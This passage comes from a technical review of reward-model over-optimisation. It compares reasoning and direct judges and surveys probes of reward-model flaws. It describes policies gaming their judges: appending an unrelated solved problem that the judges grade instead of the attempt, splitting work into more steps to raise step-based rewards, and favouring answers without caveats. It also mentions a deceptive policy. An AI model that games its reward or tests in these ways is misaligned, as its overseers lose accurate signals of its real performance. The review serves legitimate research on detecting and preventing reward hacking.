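The two studies' results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. In both, policies over-optimised against reasoning judges that were trained with GRPO alone. Policies trained against direct judges declined in the longer experiment, and most had barely begun to decline when the shorter one ended. Two results need explaining. Distilled reasoning judges did very well in one study, and direct judges did better than reasoning judges in the other.

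The difference in judge training accounts for the first of these results. When Liu and colleagues removed only the distillation stage, the reasoning judges' advantage disappeared. If this is the main cause, reasoning judges trained only on the correctness of their verdicts should offer little protection in any domain, and those trained on good reasoning should offer more. The story experiments fit the first half of this prediction. Without fine-tuning, the 4B reasoning judge led to a gold peak of 542, compared with 476 for the direct judge. Fine-tuning raised the peaks to 803 and 961 respectively. The direct judge led only after fine-tuning, which suggests that reasoning itself did not cause the reasoning judge's lower peak.

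Raychev and colleagues tested distillation in a 4B judge, and it raised accuracy only from 60.0% to 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. The reasoning came from an ordinary Qwen3-32B model, not from their gold evaluator, which writes none. The judge could therefore learn how Qwen3-32B reasons about stories, but not why the gold evaluator prefers one story to another. They did not train a policy against this judge.

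Other work also suggests that rewarding correct verdicts is not enough. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models comparing two answers often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique, whereas correct answers in mathematics rarely come from invalid reasoning. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of human experts' reasons that a judge also gave. This share fell when they trained judges on verdicts alone. A reward that required both a correct verdict and matching reasons reversed the decline and raised the share from 25% to 37%. A policy trained with the improved judge also gained 7% in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2. This gain is encouraging, but the deceptive Llama policy scored 89.6% on the same kind of test.

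Supervised reasoning explains why reasoning judges can lose their advantage, but not why direct judges should then be better. The gold evaluator's format might explain that, since reasoning judges did better under a gold judge that reasons and direct judges did better under one that does not. If similarity to the gold evaluator is the cause, the direct judges' lead should shrink or reverse when a reasoning gold evaluator scores the same stories. A shared format cannot be enough, though, because the reasoning judges trained only with GRPO shared the gold judge's format and still failed. The near tie under Qwen3-235B, which gave direct verdicts, also suggests that any advantage comes more from sharing a particular evaluator's preferences than from sharing its format.

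The use of scores in one study and pairwise verdicts in the other is a weaker explanation. *CE-RM* (2026) attributes the gap between judges' benchmark results and their usefulness in training partly to the dominance of pairwise evaluation. But if pairwise verdicts had caused the direct judges' lead, the pairwise experiment by Liu and colleagues should also have favoured direct judges. It favoured the reasoning judge, as the scores had.

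Differences between domains are harder to rule out. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges do worse when their reasoning style does not suit the task, and step-by-step analysis may miss what makes a story good. If so, the reasoning judges' advantage among general instructions should be smaller for creative prompts than for technical ones. The researchers could test this by reporting the gold scores by prompt type, at least for the period before deception set in. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the human-written pairs, so poor judgement of stories in general cannot be the explanation. Their weakness would have to appear mainly on stories that policies write.

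The training algorithms also differ. GRPO used the size of a score, or the number of wins among eight answers, while online DPO used one verdict on two stories. The effect of reasoning seems to vary even with GRPO and pairwise verdicts, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no noticeable loss on some benchmarks when they removed the reasoning. Training length may also matter. If the story runs were too short, continuing them should eventually produce a clear fall under direct judges. GRPO and online DPO steps are not equivalent, so the 1,200 steps in one study do not indicate when that fall should come.

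Researchers could test much of this without training another policy, by having people, a direct gold evaluator and a reasoning gold evaluator compare the answers saved from both studies. If the ranking of the policies changed with the gold evaluator's format, shared preferences would be the likely cause. If the ranking stayed the same, the judges' training would be the more likely cause, and researchers could then train the story judges on explanations from the people who preferred one story to the other.

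## Flaws found by probing finished reward models

Researchers can also look for a reward model's flaws without training a policy. They can give a finished model answers designed to mislead it, search for inputs with extreme scores, or examine its hidden states. The results can help trace a flaw to its source. A flaw caused by the output format should disappear when a developer switches between scalar and text-generated scores, but one caused by the base model, the training data or the text being judged should remain.

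### Misleading answers that scalar models prefer

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open scalar reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one misleading. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories. For 784 pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, which cover law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

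The table gives each model's average and its worst subcategory, as the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Average | Worst subcategory | Flaw in that subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | False authority |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Off-topic answer |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Missing caveats |
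| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | False authority |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished but wrong |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Missing caveats |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | False authority |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |

Most subcategories have about 70 test pairs, so a result of 46% is compatible with guessing, but 21% is too low for that. The 3-billion-parameter GRM model evidently gives higher scores to answers without the caveats they need. A policy trained against it could learn to sound more certain than it should.

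All eight models have a scalar head, but their weaknesses differ. In the false-authority subcategory, the smallest Skywork model reached only 33.9%, while the small InternLM2 model reached 93.5%. The scalar format alone cannot explain this difference. The models differ in training data and base model. The study includes no generative judges for comparison.

### Removing a direction from the scalar head

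The scalar head computes r = w·h, which makes some flaws easy to edit. If a misleading answer has the hidden state h_bad and the good one h_good, the misleading answer leads by

w·(h_bad − h_good).

Liu and colleagues took about 20 training pairs from each subcategory in which a model did badly and kept those where the misleading answer scored higher. They averaged the differences between the hidden states and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v, which represents what the successful misleading answers had in common. With one direction, the edited head is

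w_new = w − α (w·v) v.

Suppose the hidden state has only two entries, with w = (3, 2) and v = (0, 1). Moving one unit along v raises the original score by 2. With α = 1, the new head is (3, 0), and the same move doesn't change the score. With α = 1.25, the head is (3, −0.5), and the move lowers the score by 0.5.

The method uses three or four subcategories per model. Their directions can overlap, so it calculates a matrix P that projects onto the space they span, and sets w_new = w − αPw. The underlying language model stays the same, and scoring takes no extra computation.

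At α = 1, the average lead of the misleading answers in the selected training pairs becomes exactly zero. Liu and colleagues chose values of α from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited head penalises what it used to reward. This may create the opposite flaw. If the direction mainly represents missing caveats, a policy could raise its score by adding unnecessary caveats.

The next table averages the results over the eight models. The fine-tuned versions learned from the same training pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary preference pairs.

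| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcategories used for the edit | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other subcategories | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard set | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

These averages come from the individual results in *HARVE*. The paper's text gives smaller gains of 21.1 points on the edited subcategories and 2.4 on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark for reward models. With either set of figures, the edit clearly worked better on the targeted flaws than fine-tuning did. Its effect elsewhere is less certain because three models did slightly worse on the other subcategories, and RM-Mistral's gain of 20.7 points accounts for about half of the average gain on RM-Bench. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so the average gain there may be somewhat overstated.

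Liu and colleagues also tested whether each misleading direction simply represents length and polish. They estimated a style direction by comparing long and short good answers. Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted subcategories by 0.8 points on average. Removing the rest of each misleading direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. General style therefore explains little of the problem by itself.

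The same edit should be possible in generative judges that answer "yes" or "no" immediately, because they contain a scalar head, and a developer with access to the weights could remove a direction from it. If the judge reasons first, the mistake may already be in the reasoning, and an edit to the verdict would come too late to correct it. Liu and colleagues tested neither kind of judge, and they did not train a policy against an edited model.

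### Scoring every one-token answer

Researchers can search a reward model for flaws without starting from known examples. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open scalar reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model.

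Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The top answers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model included "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", a word for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked "freedom" first, and "opportunity" and "discovery" were also near the top. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code.

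The most worrying scores near the bottom were for words that name groups of people. The Llama model gave "homosexuals" −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06, and the Gemma model's lowest scores included "blacks". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words often appear in the rejected answers of training data meant to discourage harmful text. A policy trained against these models might learn to avoid mentioning the groups. If they are right about the cause, a generative judge trained on the same comparisons could learn the same association.

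Some of a reward model's preferences may come from its base model. More common words tended to score higher as answers to both the question about the greatest thing ever and the one about the worst. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, this effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that word frequencies from pretraining affect the reward. Generative judges are built on the same kind of pretrained model, so they may share this bias. The KL penalty would not necessarily counteract it, because the starting policy also favours common words.

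Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", also scored well on both the question about the best thing and the one about the worst thing. A policy could exploit this kind of error on many prompts, although an answer that scores high among single tokens may still score low compared with a full answer.

A scalar output makes this search easy because one pass through the model gives one repeatable number, with few ties. A judge that writes a digit from 1 to 9 would sort 128,000 answers into at most nine groups. Using its expected score over the nine digits would restore a fine ranking, still in one pass if the judge doesn't reason first. A judge that writes about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer, as the high-effort judges in the previous section did, would generate about 125 million tokens for one question. Sampling new reasoning could also change the ranking.

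Longer answers are too numerous to test exhaustively, since a Llama 3 vocabulary gives about 16 billion answers of just two tokens. For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues used the gradient of the score to search for promising token changes. This method works with scalar scores and token probabilities, but not with a sampled digit, which has no gradient. Researchers can therefore find flaws more easily in scalar models, so a longer list of known flaws does not mean that scalar models have more of them.

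### Larger margins and longer hidden states

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace one weakness to Bradley-Terry training. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model keeps improving on its training data but not on new prompts or answers, which most researchers would call overfitting. They then test whether this overfitting also harms a policy.

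Their explanation starts from the geometry of the scalar head:

r = (length of w) × (length of h) × (cosine of the angle between them).

Bradley-Terry training can keep widening the margins, but in the models Hong and colleagues trained, the length of w stayed close to its initial value of 1. Training instead moved the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers further apart, and the lengths of the hidden states became more varied.

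The length of the hidden state can distort scores on unfamiliar text. Suppose w has length 1, and two answers have hidden states at the same angle to it, with a cosine of 0.2. If the hidden states have lengths 10 and 15, the scores are 2 and 3. An unfamiliar answer whose hidden state has length 50 would score 10 at the same angle, even though its direction is no closer to what the head rewards. Hong and colleagues suspect that these differences in hidden-state length are a major reason why reward models do badly on new data.

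One study trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons of answers from 17 language models, labelled by ArmoRM, another reward model. On new prompts, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores had a rank correlation with ArmoRM's of 0.705 when the answers came from the same 17 models, and 0.587 when they came from four others. New styles of answer therefore caused a problem that new prompts alone did not, which matters because a policy's style also changes during training.

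The proposed fix adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average reward in the batch)².

The average covers both chosen and rejected answers. With this penalty, the hidden-state lengths varied less and the models agreed better with ArmoRM on all four kinds of test data. Results from two other losses partly support the explanation. A loss that stops rewarding margins above a fixed size sometimes beat ordinary Bradley-Terry training on answers from new models, while a loss that pushes margins even wider did consistently worse. But normalising the rewards to remove the effect of their size did worse in every test, so the lengths apparently also contain useful information.

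The measured reduction in spread is better supported than Hong and colleagues' explanation for it, which is that the penalty pulls back each extreme reward in proportion to its size. The derivative of their formula with respect to any single reward depends only on the batch average. For example, a batch with rewards of +100 and −100 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty.

The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with RLOO against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one with the penalty and one without. ArmoRM served as the gold evaluator. With the ordinary model, the gold score stopped improving in the second half of training while the proxy score kept rising. With the penalty, both scores rose throughout. This is direct evidence that changing the loss can delay over-optimisation without changing the output format, though it covers only one pair of reward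 models and one policy.

Results with a larger reward model also favoured the penalty. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7% and its answers became 40% shorter. But the ordinary reward model in this comparison was a finished public one, so other differences in training could have contributed. The strongest penalty tested barely changed the reward model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench, but raised its accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%.

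The weakness comes from training with a loss that sets no target margin. A scalar head trained by regression has such a target, but a generative judge trained on single labels of "A" or "B" does not, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits move apart. The judge's verdict probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the reward from one strange answer, but the judge could still become too confident on unfamiliar text.

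### Appended solutions that fool generative judges

Policy training, rather than a probe, revealed the clearest flaw in generative reward models. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter judges to check mathematics solutions in text. One judge gave only a final "yes" or "no". Another marked each step correct or incorrect before its verdict, and a third also explained each mark. The researchers then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on the final verdicts.

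Without rules on the form of a solution, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem it could solve. The judges graded the appended solution instead of the attempt at the assigned problem. The training reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero. Written explanations gave no protection against this trick. With both judges that marked solution steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while the policy trained on verdicts alone improved until about training step 400 and then collapsed.

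Rahman and colleagues describe their exploitation patterns as unique to generative reward models, but they did not train a policy against a scalar model for comparison. A judge that writes an analysis can analyse the wrong text, but the written analysis cannot be the whole cause, because the judge that wrote only a verdict also failed. A scalar head might well make the same mistake, since it would receive the same combined text and usually compute its score from the last token, right after the appended solution.

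The remedy was to restrict the input with a program that gave zero reward unless the solution had exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With this rule, the policy trained against the explaining judge averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, up from 34.5% before reinforcement learning. A policy rewarded for matching the known answers reached 43.9%. The rule works because mathematics solutions have a fixed form, so it would not have stopped the deceptive answers that misled the gold judge in the experiments on general instructions.

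Two other tricks came from the formulas that turned marks into rewards. One formula was

r = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict, 0 or 1).

A policy can raise the share of correct steps by splitting easy work into more steps. In an example from training, the policy's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. If one step is wrong in each version, that raises the share from 0.947 to 0.974. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution in a single step. Scalar scores for individual steps would create the same incentives if a developer combined them using these formulas.

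### Testing both formats with the same changes

To tell whether format causes a flaw, researchers need to make the same changes to the inputs of both kinds of model. *Reward Auditor*, by Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), provides a statistical test that could serve this purpose. The test covers ten kinds of change, including noise in the user's prompt and differences in the style of the answers. For each pair of answers, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the model's confidence in the better answer before and after the change.

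The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. If confidence falls by 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.5. A separate permutation test randomly reverses the signs of the falls to estimate how often chance would produce such a result. The method can detect a model becoming less certain even when it still ranks every pair correctly.

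Zang and colleagues describe scalar heads, generative models and the implicit rewards of DPO as different ways to obtain the reward. A comparison between formats would have to account for the range of the scores. If the scores were verdict probabilities, as in the one-image version of *RewardDance*, the confidence could not exceed 73%, whereas unbounded scalar scores can bring it close to 100%. Comparing raw falls in confidence would therefore make the verdict probability look more stable than it is. Dividing by the standard deviation removes much of this difference in scale. A fair comparison would also need the same base model and training data for both formats.

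### How soon a policy finds a flaw

A probe can show that a flaw exists and that a search can reach it. How soon a policy will exploit the flaw depends on how often it generates answers that trigger it. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, the policy generated 16 solutions per problem. If the reported batch size of 256 is the number of problems, the policy generated about 410,000 solutions in the first 100 steps. A trick that the starting policy uses once in 100,000 solutions would appear about four times in those steps. One that it uses once in a billion would have only a 0.04% chance of appearing, unless training made it more likely first.

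Once a trick appears, it can spread quickly, especially on hard problems, because GRPO gives a large advantage to the only solution in a group that earns a reward.

A static test with appended solutions could have revealed the flaw in all three judges that Rahman and colleagues trained, but it would not have predicted that one policy would collapse several hundred steps later than the others. Researchers could make forecasts from such tests more informative by measuring how probable each flawed answer is under the policy at the start of training and at several points during it.
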